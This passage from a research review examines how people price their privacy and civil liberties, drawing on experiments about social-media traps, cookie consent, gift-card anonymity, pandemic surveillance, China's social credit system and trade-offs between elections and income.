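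Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan reached a related result in *The Economics of Social Data* (2022). They studied a firm that buys consumers' data and resells it to businesses, which can use it to set prices. This firm, too, can pay each consumer less because other consumers' data helps predict what she will do.

These models do not show how much of the low price of real data has this cause. For this explanation to hold, people would also need some idea of how much others have already revealed about them. Still, 46% of respondents in the 2022 Annenberg survey agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their personal data online. In the model, a person surrounded by people who share their data would be nearly right to think so. She could reasonably resign herself to what others had done and accept a low price for her data, while still objecting strongly to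 the arrangement.

### Using a product because others do

People can also choose a product they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. As in Alizadeh and Gilardi's experiments, a random offer determined the payment, so students had no reason to exaggerate. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual economic measure, both products made their users considerably better off.

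The researchers then asked the students to imagine that all other participating students at their university had also received an offer to quit. The averages fell to $39 and $37, presumably because an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

Finally, each student chose whether all participating students at her university, including herself, should deactivate their accounts. Those who wanted this then said how much money they would give up to get it. On average, including the students who would have needed payment, TikTok users would give up $24 and Instagram users $6. By their own valuation, about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if everyone quit.

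How much a user values an app depends on what she compares it with. The average TikTok user values having the app at $55 when others keep it, but values a campus without TikTok at $24 more than the present situation. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $55 + $24 = $79 worse for her than nobody having it. For Instagram, the figure is $47 + $6 = $53. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted everyone to leave.

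To check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which people do not use to keep up with their friends. Users placed a large positive value on these apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up.

The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers promised to carry out the campus-wide deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. But students on average had put the chance of it happening for Instagram at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to quit. Many users also declined to take part, including more than half of those on Instagram. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. The sums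 are therefore probably too pessimistic for students in general, though a large minority would still be caught in the trap.

Fear of missing out is different from objecting to a norm violation, but the result shows that people can use a product without being glad it exists. A student might use a chatbot mainly because her classmates do, and a programmer because his colleagues have become faster. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) therefore asked respondents separately whether each AI system should exist and whether they would use it.

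### Tracking or a fee in Europe

Many European websites now ask visitors to either accept ad tracking or pay. Meta began offering this choice to Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union in November 2023, with an ad-free subscription that started at €9.99 a month.

The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against Meta that month. The group quoted the head of contentpass, which provides such payment systems, as saying that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative is a €1.99 fee. It contrasted this with surveys in which only 3% to 10% of people wanted companies to use their data for targeted advertising. If both figures applied to the same people, about nine in ten would be accepting a use of their data that they did not want.

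Neither source is neutral, since contentpass sells the system and noyb campaigns against it. The 99.9% figure is also a poor measure of how people feel about tracking. Someone who wants to read one article is unlikely to subscribe, however much she dislikes being tracked. And a fee measures what people will pay to keep a right, which may be much less than they would want for giving it up.

The price of refusing also matters. In the cookie-banner experiment *Designing Consent*, people could refuse for free, and they accepted all cookies only somewhat more than half the time. The websites and visitors were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who click "accept" beside a price would click "reject" if rejecting were free.

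In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that in most cases large platforms cannot obtain valid consent if they only let users choose between being tracked and paying a fee.

### The case for trusting choices

Many economists would still give more weight to what people do. Acemoglu and colleagues note that some have argued that markets can balance privacy against the benefits of data, or even that markets produce too little data sharing.

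A statement about companies collecting data "without my knowing it" invites disagreement, and the 79% who wanted Congress to act did not have to say what they would give up in return, such as free services or lower prices. People can also think a deal is unfair and still gain from it. A tenant may believe his rent is outrageous and still be much better off with the flat than without it. If a law abolished every deal people called unfair, some of those people would lose things they wanted.

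People's choices also predict what they will do next better than their opinions do. A company that wants to know whether customers will keep using its app on the present terms will learn more from their past behaviour than from their opinion of its data policy. The supermarket survey even gives this view some support, since people who thought such exchanges were fair were much more likely to accept one.

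But a choice only shows which of the available options someone prefers. Visitors who accept tracking prefer it to paying a fee, and Ana prefers $22.20 to keeping the little privacy Beth has left her. Neither choice shows what they would do if they could refuse for free, or if everyone refused together.

The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues is the strongest reply to the economists because it also relies on choices. The same students who wanted $55 to quit TikTok on their own would pay $24 to have everyone quit. No single user can make everyone quit, but a law could come close. A product's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its users would oppose restrictions on it.

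## How stable is the price people put on privacy?

Choices are a good guide to what people value only if the same person, offered the same options, would choose the same way again. If choices are that stable, a researcher could measure once how much benefit makes up for a loss of privacy, and a company could plan around the answer. Several experiments have tested whether choices are this stable by keeping the options fixed and changing something that should not matter.

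### The gift card experiment

Acquisti and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Assistants at the entrances of two women's clothing stores offered shoppers a gift card for completing a short survey about spending money. The survey was a decoy. Every woman outside a control group could leave with either an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to her name.

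The women were randomly assigned different starting points. Some received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, in effect selling their privacy for $2. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, in effect buying privacy for $2. The rest held neither card and chose from a sheet that described one or the other first.

| How the choice began | Share who chose the anonymous card |
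|---|---|
| Holding the $10 anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Holding neither, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Holding neither, named card described first | 26.7% |
| Holding the $12 named card | 9.7% |

Standard theory predicts the same share in every row. It assumes that a shopper's satisfaction, u, depends on the money and privacy she ends up with, so she takes the anonymous card if

u($10, anonymous) > u($12, named)

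This condition does not depend on which card she held first or read about first. Individual women will differ, but random assignment should give each group about the same proportion for whom the condition holds. Standard theory allows WTA to be slightly larger than WTP, because someone who already owns a piece of privacy is a little richer than someone who has to buy it. This effect cannot explain the table, because all four groups were offered the same final outcomes.

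Women who began with anonymity were five times as likely to end with it as women who began without it. The order had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance (p = .056). Carelessness probably doesn't explain these results, because 95.7% of the control group took the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

Part of the difference may be a general reluctance to swap, which people also show with ordinary goods. Acquisti and colleagues argue that the effect is larger for privacy. They assume that each woman who chose anonymity valued it at $2 and that the others valued it at nothing. The average value is then 0.52 × $2 = $1.04 among those who started with anonymity and about $0.19 among those who started without it, a ratio of roughly 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary goods. This comparison is rough because the experiment offered only one price, so a woman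 who would have refused $50 counts the same as one who would have accepted $2.01. But even if reluctance to swap is the whole cause, a company has reason to care about the starting point, because it usually decides whether its customers start with privacy.

The women who chose anonymity mostly said they did not want to be tracked, and only one mentioned safety. The choice also did not clearly match later purchases. The researchers recorded eight purchases at the lingerie chain Victoria's Secret, all on named cards.

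### Paying for privacy and selling it

The gap is much wider in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019), a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep her data private but would want $80 a month to allow access to it. That ratio is 16 to 1, while studies of other goods often find about 2 to 1. People also wanted more money when the researchers reminded them that the data included health information than when they reminded them about demographic details.

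Survey respondents can ask for $80 without losing a real offer, so some of them may have been protesting. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested to Acquisti and colleagues that both high selling prices and low buying prices could be protests. Sellers would ask for a lot to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and buyers would offer little because paying more would concede that they were not already entitled to privacy. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap, but if Frederick is right, some people may offer little because they strongly believe privacy is a right.

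People who name high prices for their privacy can still accept small real offers. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) found that average WTA was dramatically higher than what people would pay for protection in every hypothetical scenario they tried. But when offered a fixed sum, the vast majority of participants chose the money over privacy, even when the sum was very small. This held whether they were selling data or declining to protect it. The mall shoppers were more reluctant to sell, since half of those who started with anonymity turned down $2.

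The price people put on privacy here differs sixteenfold depending on who holds the right to it at the start. This is a reason to give less weight to the finding that few of the AI users in Zou's survey had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

### Cash or services

The price people put on privacy also depends on the form of payment. In eleven experiments, Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters (2023), in *Intransitivity of consumer preferences for privacy*, compared what people wanted for their data in cash with what they wanted in goods. In one task, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Putting a Price on Private Data*, they asked for three hours of participants' location data. Participants said how much cash they would need, then how many units of a good, such as e-books or months of Netflix, they would need instead. Finally, they said how much cash they would take in place of those goods.

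Suppose a man wants either $50 or six e-books for his location data, but would accept $30 in place of the e-books. He then values the same data at both $50 and $30. Economists call such preferences intransitive, because they do not fit into any consistent order. Participants' answers followed this pattern: they valued their data more when they priced it in cash than when they priced it in goods. The pattern also appeared across ten types of data, including browsing history and a saliva sample.

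The researchers' explanation is that a cash offer makes people think harder about what their data is worth. Technology companies almost always offer services, such as a free chatbot, in exchange for data. People may therefore accept less for their data when they are offered a useful product instead of money. This is some of the better evidence that usefulness is especially effective at winning people over, but on this account it works because users think less about what they are giving up.

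The discrepancy disappeared when people had a price to go by. Online workers, who knew the going rate for their labour, valued it equally in cash and in goods. Participants also valued their location data equally in both after the researchers told them its market price was $51.50. They may have found the figure informative, or they may have just repeated it.

The price people put on their data depends partly on the prices suggested to them. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, studied how much money more than 5,000 Facebook users and online panellists would accept for their data. Suggesting low prices instead of high ones cut valuations by 37% to 53%. Defaults mattered less. People asked for 14% to 21% more when they had to opt in to sharing than when they had to opt out. About one person in five wanted more than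 $100, the most the researchers offered.

### Imaginary prices and realistic ones

Many of these figures come from questions about imaginary sales, and researchers have often assumed that people exaggerate their concern when nothing is at stake. Tan, Sharif and colleagues tested this in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* (2018). They asked 434 people to price seven pieces of personal information, such as their age and phone number, for six kinds of buyer. Some believed they were selling in a working market run by the researchers' university. Others helped to "evaluate" a market that did not yet exist, and the rest imagined one.

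Prices were not generally higher in the imaginary markets than in the real ones, and people were no more likely to refuse to sell. This study measured prices, whereas the earlier one by Norberg and colleagues measured disclosure and found that people disclose more than they say they will. The two findings can both be true, because someone may name the same price in real and imaginary markets and still hand over her phone number without a thought when a shop assistant asks for it.

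The average price also reflects only the people who stayed in the study. About 40% of those assigned to the realistic markets dropped out, compared with 9% in the imaginary ones. On a standard questionnaire, those who stayed were no less concerned about privacy than the participants in the imaginary markets. But Tan and colleagues suspect that the dropouts cared more about privacy, and their pilot data support this. Dropping out amounts to refusing the offer, and the average price leaves out these refusals. The main analysis also excluded outlying prices, which ran from $250 to $10 billion. Some participants had apparently set very high prices to show their discontent at being asked.

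Sharing information first lowered the price people put on it in some cases. One group logged in with their Google accounts and saw what the researchers had collected before naming their prices. They wanted $9.20 for their phone number and $8.01 for their home address, while people who had not yet logged in wanted $13.82 and $10.60. There was no general effect across all seven items, but the result fits a worry raised by Acquisti and colleagues that people who feel they have little privacy will value it less, sell more of it, and then feel they have even less.

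### Known and unknown odds

The price people put on privacy also depends on how precisely they know the risk. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, the threat of a data leak made people less willing to use the AI when they knew only that the odds were between 10% and 50%, but not when they knew the odds were 30%.

The researchers' explanation, that vague odds made people pessimistic, does not require anyone's feelings about privacy to have changed. By the privacy calculus, a participant who is neutral about gambling should share as long as

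c < 15 − 30p

Here 15 is the extra value of the better basket in coins, 30 is the cost of a leak, p is the probability she expects and c is her dislike of a leak. At 30%, she refuses only if her dislike is worth more than 6 coins. If she suspects the probability is 40%, anything over 3 coins is enough, and at 50% any dislike is enough. A dislike worth 4 coins would therefore have no effect at the known odds but could lead her to refuse when the odds are vague.

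Pessimism is an incomplete explanation, because it should also have put people off the lottery with the same vague odds, and it did not. Perhaps people assume the worst about leaks in particular. Participants reported stronger feelings of betrayal about a leak than about losing the lottery, but these feelings were no stronger when the odds were vague. Each group had only about 100 people, and the result for preference data was barely significant (p = .048).

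Earlier experiments, which Erlei and colleagues review, pointed in the opposite direction. In one from 2005, people valued their information less when they were unsure who would receive it and how the recipient might use it. In another, people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when it would mean a loss. So uncertainty can raise or lower the price, and which it does may depend on whether people have the danger in mind when they decide.

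Users of AI products can rarely know how likely a violation is. A woman who lets an AI agent manage her email cannot look up the chance that it will forward a private message without permission, and its developer may not know either. Her decision to use it depends on how likely she thinks this is and how much she would mind. An observer who sees only her decision cannot tell whether she would not mind at all or would mind terribly but thinks the chance is one in a million. A widely reported incident would raise her estimate of the risk either way, but it would give her a reason to leave only if she minded. People's use of a product before such an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether they will keep using it afterward.

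People seem to recognise that their first answer is provisional. Participants in Cofone's experiment valued the chance to decide later, after learning more, whether to share personal information for a small payment, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *New study challenges assumptions about our attitudes to data privacy online*. Someone who already knew what she was agreeing to would have little reason to value that chance.

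### What holds steady

People are more consistent when they compare one loss of privacy with another. In *Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Lee and Weber, 2025), participants made trade-offs between two areas of personal information, and 63% chose without contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. That is about the same share as in other domains, so the inconsistency of the rest is not peculiar to privacy.

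Rankings of different kinds of data are especially stable. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the average order from least to most valuable was gender, age, relationship status, occupation, email address, home address and phone number. It was the same for every kind of buyer and at every level of realism. More than half of the participants in the realistic markets had exactly this ranking, out of 5,040 possible ones.

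Similar rankings appear across countries. Prince and Wallsten (2020), in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, surveyed people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia and Argentina. Respondents chose between packages that differed in what a company would share and how much it would pay them each month. On average, they wanted $8.44 a month for their bank balance, $7.56 for their fingerprint, $6.05 to let a company read their texts, and $1.82 for their location. When the company was a mobile phone carrier, respondents in all six countries valued contacts most, followed by browsing history, location and freedom from advertising texts.

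The amounts were much less uniform. Germans wanted $15.43 a month to share their bank balance, while Americans wanted $4.99. People in several Latin American countries would pay a little to receive some advertisements. Respondents in every country wanted more money to share their contacts with their carrier than with Facebook.

Prince and Wallsten also showed a random half of respondents a statement about the benefits of giving other companies access to data. The statement made little difference to the prices they put on privacy. This suggests that companies may struggle to win people over by describing benefits, but the statement was mainly about better-targeted advertising, which probably excites few people.

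To check their figures, Prince and Wallsten compared the $1.20 a month that Americans wanted for sharing their smartphone location with an estimate from a 2013 study that people would pay $1.19 to hide it from apps. The match is less reassuring than it looks because the first figure is a WTA and the second a WTP, and the experiments above suggest that these should be far apart. The two studies' figures for advertising differed by a factor of two.

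Some of the variation in the price people put on privacy may come from their circumstances rather than from the people themselves. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2022) separates two reasons for withholding data: an intrinsic preference, which is a taste for privacy in itself, and an instrumental preference, which comes from the money a person expects to lose if a company learns something about her. In the formula for the privacy calculus, these correspond roughly to c and to p × L. For example, a driver who doesn't mind her insurer knowing where she goes may still refuse to share her data because she speeds and expects a higher premium. According to INFORMS's *Study Points to the Need to Look at Privacy Decisions*, instrumental preferences are more likely to change with the situation because they depend on what the company does with the data.

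In the 2021 version of the paper, Lin put the average intrinsic value at between $0.14 and $2.37 for each demographic detail, but people differed widely. Tan and colleagues also found large differences between people. The type of information, the buyer and the other factors they measured explained only 13% of the variation in prices. Adding a term for each participant's general tendency to ask for more or less raised this to 75%, which means that a person who wanted a lot for her email address usually wanted a lot for everything else too.

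There is less evidence on whether the same people's prices change over time. When Tan and colleagues let 53 participants revise their prices after logging in with Google, 42 left them unchanged. This shows consistency only over a few minutes, and some participants may have left their prices alone because they wanted to finish.

Erlei and colleagues told participants what had happened in the first round, then ran a second. People whose data had leaked raised their bids for protection by about 3 coins, but people who had lost the lottery did not. Even so, those who had suffered a leak or lost the lottery had about six times the odds of using the AI in the second round. The researchers suggest that people had become used to leaks or resigned to them. But only participants who had chosen the AI in the first round could have suffered either loss, so the higher odds may largely reflect the same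 people choosing it again.

Over longer periods, researchers have mostly compared different people. Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, examined about three million responses to market research surveys from 2001 to 2008. Refusals to reveal information became more common, and the difference between older and younger people grew. Prince and Wallsten later found that older people still generally put a higher price on privacy. In the Annenberg surveys, Americans rejected secret data collection in return for a discount almost as often in 2022 as in 2015. None of this suggests that the public is gradually becoming less concerned about privacy, though neither the market research surveys nor the Annenberg surveys measured a price.

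Privacy preferences are stable mostly in relative terms, such as which data people guard most closely and which people guard it most. The benefit needed to make up for a loss of privacy is much less stable, because it changes with the default, the form of payment and the risk people have in mind. A company can predict fairly well that users will object more to an AI system reading their texts than to one knowing their location, but a benefit large enough to win them over today might not be enough if a regulator changed the default or a leak changed their estimate of the risk.

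## When do citizens accept surveillance or lost liberties for safety?

Governments also collect people's data and limit what they may do, but they usually offer safety in return. Citizens can rarely opt out, so researchers have mostly asked them what they would accept, and have found that frightened people will agree to a great deal. How long they keep agreeing seems to depend on whether the danger lasts and whether they trust the government.

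### Rights during the pandemic

The largest study of this kind, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), uses about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most came from a weekly survey that ran in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. A more detailed survey in spring 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea.

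Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis for the health and well-being of society. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77% were willing on average, with shares ranging from 42% in Japan to about 61% in the United States and 83% in China.

People were less willing to give up rights when asked about a specific one. Across all weeks of the survey, about 75% were willing to sacrifice their rights in general, but only 57% would relax privacy protections and let the government see their personal data. The same share would suspend democratic procedures.

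The detailed survey also asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19 a policy would have to save before the respondent supported it. The average answer was 49 for tracking the phones of people who had tested positive and 55 for tracking everyone's. Respondents wanted 43 lives saved before the government could even recommend staying at home, and only 52 before it could arrest people for going out. Many people may simply have chosen a number near the middle of the scale, so the order of the policies is more informative than the numbers.

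### How much difference fear makes

Alsan and colleagues describe the decision with a simple rule. Person *i* is willing to give up liberty *j* if

R<sub>i</sub> > c<sub>ij</sub>

where R is the health risk she perceives and c is the level of risk at which she would give up that particular liberty. Someone who regarded a liberty as sacred would have a threshold that no risk could reach.

Frightened people were more willing to give up rights, but they may also differ from calmer people in other ways. To test whether fear itself made the difference, the researchers first used weekly changes in local death rates, which made people more worried about their own health, the elderly and the hospitals. They compared each region with itself over time and adjusted for lockdowns and other policies. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in worry (a standard deviation measures how much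 people typically differ) made people 10.5 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights, 12.9 points more willing to relax privacy protections and 22.9 points more willing to suspend democratic procedures.

They also ran an experiment in every country in the detailed survey except China. They showed a random half of respondents an explanation of how quickly the virus could spread, how it could overwhelm hospitals and how public health measures could slow it. From this experiment, they estimated that a one standard deviation increase in worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 points and willingness to relax privacy protections by 20.3 points.

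Alsan and colleagues compare these effects with the gap between the average Chinese and the average American respondent. On an index of all the privacy questions, the gap was 0.778 standard deviations, and worry moved people 0.647 in the direction of the Chinese average, or 83% of the gap. On the index of rights in general, the gap was 0.512 and the effect was 0.348, or 68%.

But the experiment did not frighten anyone this much. The explanation raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations, which implies that it made people about 0.128 × 20.3 = 2.6 percentage points more willing to relax privacy protections. The larger figures assume that the effect grows in proportion to the worry. Estimates based on death rates were broadly similar, which gives the larger figures some independent support.

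The explanation also showed how restrictions could save lives, so some respondents may have become more willing to accept them because they now thought the restrictions would work, and not only out of fear. The researchers adjusted for worries about surveillance and the economy, but this does not separate fear from belief in the restrictions. This distinction hardly matters for whether benefits increase tolerance, because people who are more afraid and people who have more faith in the restrictions both expect more benefit from giving up the right.

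The one exception was that greater worry had no detectable effect on whether people accepted closed borders, advice to stay at home or arrests for going out.

The survey answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In the experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised interest in a contact-tracing app by 22 percentage points; average interest in the control group was 47.5%. This measured only interest in learning more about the app, which is a much smaller commitment than keeping it on a phone for months. In a separate survey, participants decided whether the researchers should give $1,000 of research funds to a group such as Privacy International, and whether to promote petitions against lockdowns, curfews and compulsory vaccination. Their decisions were closely related to their answers to the questions about rights.

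### Who is less willing

Black Americans were 8 percentage points less willing than white Americans to give up rights for protection during the COVID-19 pandemic. A simple weighing of benefits would have put them among the most willing, because the disease hit them especially hard. Across countries, people in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than those in the richest quarter, and people without a degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. South Koreans who had left the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were also substantially less willing than other South Koreans.

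Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans hold on to their rights because they struggled so long for them and have few other routes to political power. Something similar may be true of the other groups. A person who expects the authorities to treat her well risks less by giving them more power.

This could also help to explain a finding from China. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed opinion on social credit, a set of government schemes that reward and punish citizens according to how trustworthy they seem. Kostka was surprised that wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved of the schemes most strongly, since one might expect them to know most about the risks to privacy. Kostka thinks they associate the schemes with benefits and honest dealing instead of lost privacy.

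In both cases, the average acceptance is too reassuring, because a majority may agree to a measure that mainly burdens the people who rejected it.

### When the danger recedes

People's willingness to give up rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between March and mid-June 2020, as cases dropped and worry eased. The link between worry and willingness hardly changed. Over ten months, people who were one standard deviation more worried were on average about 11 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their rights. This difference ranged from 4 points in Singapore to 15 in the United States.

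This is what one would expect if people's thresholds stayed the same and only the risk changed, though Alsan and colleagues did not try to show that the thresholds were fixed. A government with majority support for tracking phones during a bad month could therefore lose that support by bringing the disease under control. The researchers conclude that governments need safeguards to ensure that restrictions end when the crisis does.

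Americans had faced a similar choice after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Using a national survey from shortly afterwards, Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But those who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberties for security, however threatened they felt. As in the pandemic surveys, African Americans were much less willing than others to give up liberties.

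The share of Americans who trusted their political authorities rose above 60% immediately after the attacks, its highest level since 1966, but fell back to about 30% by late 2004, according to an essay from the Independent Institute. The essay argues that people will keep trading liberty for security only if they both feel threatened and are willing to trust the government. AI companies start from a weaker position, since few of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted them.

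Pew Research Center polls show the same rise and fall. Soon after the attacks, 55% of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, 40% did. Pew has also asked whether people worry more that anti-terrorism policies go too far in restricting civil liberties or do not go far enough to protect the country. In 2010, 32% chose "too far" and 47% "not far enough". In July 2013, shortly after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, 47% chose "too far" and 35% "not far enough". By December 2015, after terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, the figures were 28% and 56%.

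After Snowden's disclosures revealed what people had been giving up for safety, many became less willing to accept the trade, even though the disclosures contained nothing new about terrorism. The reversal two years later suggests that such a shift need not be permanent, since a new threat can make people willing again.

People may also keep quiet about surveillance without accepting it. Davis (2007) points out in the introduction to *Negative Liberty* that nobody formally asked Americans to trade away liberties after 2001. The government made many of these changes by executive order or through quietly announced rules, so most people could not have noticed them. Davis also draws on Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is unpopular avoid voicing it and so make it seem rarer than it is. Few people in late 2001 wanted to look unpatriotic.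 A lack of political opposition can therefore come from ignorance or social pressure as well as resignation.

### What people know about social credit

China's social credit system shows how much public support can depend on what people have heard. In surveys, almost 80% of Chinese citizens support the system, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. By 2018, 43 city governments were running pilot schemes. Penalties could include losing access to trains, good schools, government jobs and loans. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters.

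*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment testing whether people would still support China's social credit system if they knew about its political uses. The researchers randomly divided 750 students at three Chinese universities into four groups. One group read about the system keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it punishing a citizen for criticising the government. A third read about both uses, and a comparison group read about neither.

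Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points. Reading about social order did not raise it, probably because the students had already heard about the benefits many times. Of 646 reports by China's three most important state media outlets, only 2.8% contained anything negative, and only one sentence in one report touched on possible political repression. The information about repression had a larger effect on students who relied only on state media.

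A company in the same position would gain little by advertising its benefits again, but could lose support if its customers learned something new about the costs. The loss in this experiment was moderate, however, and support was still about 6.6 out of 10. Either most of these students thought the benefits were worth some repression, or they did not say what they thought. Students at elite universities have much to lose by criticising the government, so the true fall could be larger than the measured one. Stanford SCCEI adds that support may be hard to win back after such a revelation, but the experiment did not follow the students long enough to test this.

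Xu, Krueger and Hutchison found that the kind of behaviour the state monitors and the way the media present the social credit system both shape Chinese citizens' views of it, according to the University of Rhode Island news item *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026).

### Surveillance with AI

Social credit is less of a test of AI than its reputation suggests, because most of the local schemes helped government offices share data and made little use of advanced algorithms.

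Live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a police watch list, is a better example. Opinion on it is also divided. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, in *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), found that acceptance of the technology was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. These surveys are several years old, and they don't measure how many arrests or prevented crimes it would take to win over the people who object.

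An experiment on AI traffic management may come closer to answering that sort of question. An and Zhu (2026) registered the design of *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* in March 2026 and planned to recruit 2,000 people. Participants first rate the importance of traffic efficiency, road safety and the privacy of personal data from 1 to 9. Then 1,800 of them make two choices between imaginary traffic systems, which vary in how much they improve efficiency, how safe they are and what data they collect. The other 200 read a neutral description. Everyone then rates the three goals again.

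The choices should show how much efficiency or safety makes up for more data collection. The second set of ratings will show whether having to choose changes what people say they value. If people rate privacy lower after trading it away twice, a public debate about trade-offs could weaken their attachment to privacy. The registry gives an end date of 31 December 2026 and lists no results.

### How much money would replace elections?

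In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) studied what people would want in return for losing democracy, a more basic loss than the partial loss of privacy that surveillance usually involves. They ran a conjoint experiment in which about 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States compared imaginary societies. The societies varied in whether they had free elections and public health care, how equal they were, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and how much the respondent and the average person would earn.

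The price of elections is the extra income that would make up for not having them. In the Americans' ratings, elections had a weight of 0.516, and extra income equal to the national average had a weight of 0.235. The price was therefore 0.516 ÷ 0.235, or about 2.2 times the average income, so the pay of someone on an average income would have to more than triple. The price was 2.4 times the average income for the French and 1.7 times for Brazilians.

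These prices go well beyond the choices people faced. The incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the largest difference anyone saw was 0.45 of an average income. The American price is almost five times that. Respondents were never offered triple pay, so their choices show only that a modest raise would not make up for losing elections.

Respondents also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. If two societies differed only in having elections, about a quarter of respondents would be expected to choose the one without them. Adserà and colleagues calculated that for a majority to choose it, everyone's income would have to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France and about 500% in the United States. Changes other than income could also produce a majority in France. If only the society without elections had public health care, predicted support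 for the democratic one fell to slightly above 50%. If the society without elections also rewarded effort over connections, a slight majority of the French preferred it.

The same researchers have since repeated the experiment in eight countries with a much wider range of incomes. Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) report in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* that Americans would give up free elections for roughly two to three times the average income, while respondents in urban China would accept about a quarter to a third of it. The value people placed on income and safety varied much less between countries. The low figure in China might reflect what people there want from a government, or how little they expect from elections they have never had.

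The newer experiment also tested whether money makes people mind the loss of elections less or only outweighs it. The effect of elections did not depend on how much a society paid the respondent, so the money only outweighed the loss.

Each extra unit of income also mattered less than the one before. An increase from 2 to 2.5 times the national average hardly changed people's ratings. So the richer people are, the more money it takes to make up for the same loss.

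### Safety buys more than wealth

People may give up democratic rights for safety even when they would not do so for money. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran a similar experiment with about 1,000 people in each of six countries: Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Respondents generally preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them. They would not give up elections to be wealthier than most people, or for better health care or less corruption.

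Other parts of democracy were cheaper. The table shows how much each change altered a country's chance of being chosen, on average:

| Difference between two countries | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Very safe instead of very dangerous | 21 |
| Free and fair elections instead of another way of choosing leaders | 14 to 21 |
| Free expression and assembly instead of severe repression | 12 |
| Being wealthier than most instead of poorer than most | 12 |
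| A leader who must respect courts and the legislature instead of one who can almost always bypass them | 7 |

On these figures, the average respondent values becoming rich instead of poor about as much as being able to speak freely, and more than having courts that can restrain the leader. *Are people equally willing to trade different dimensions of democracy*, an experiment with 3,033 people in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, found a similar pattern for restraints on leaders. Participants were reluctant to give up elections and political rights for material and physical security, but more willing to give up the mechanisms that hold leaders to account.

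Northwestern University (2026) described an American experiment under the heading that financial interests trump democracy. Participants chose between countries that differed in the rule of law, political equality, freedom of expression and economic well-being. The main features that varied did not include elections, which people are least willing to give up, and this may partly explain why the experiment could be described that way.

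Surveillance has more in common with the items people would give up for smaller gains than with elections. It intrudes on a civil liberty, and courts and other independent checks are the usual way to limit it. The large gains people would demand for giving up elections are therefore a poor guide to what they would want in return for being watched. An AI system that clearly made a dangerous city safe might win wide acceptance for intrusive monitoring, at least while people remembered the danger. But most AI products offer convenience or higher earnings, and the evidence that people will give up liberties for safety does not show that they would give them up for these benefits.

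## What do workers accept in return for being monitored?

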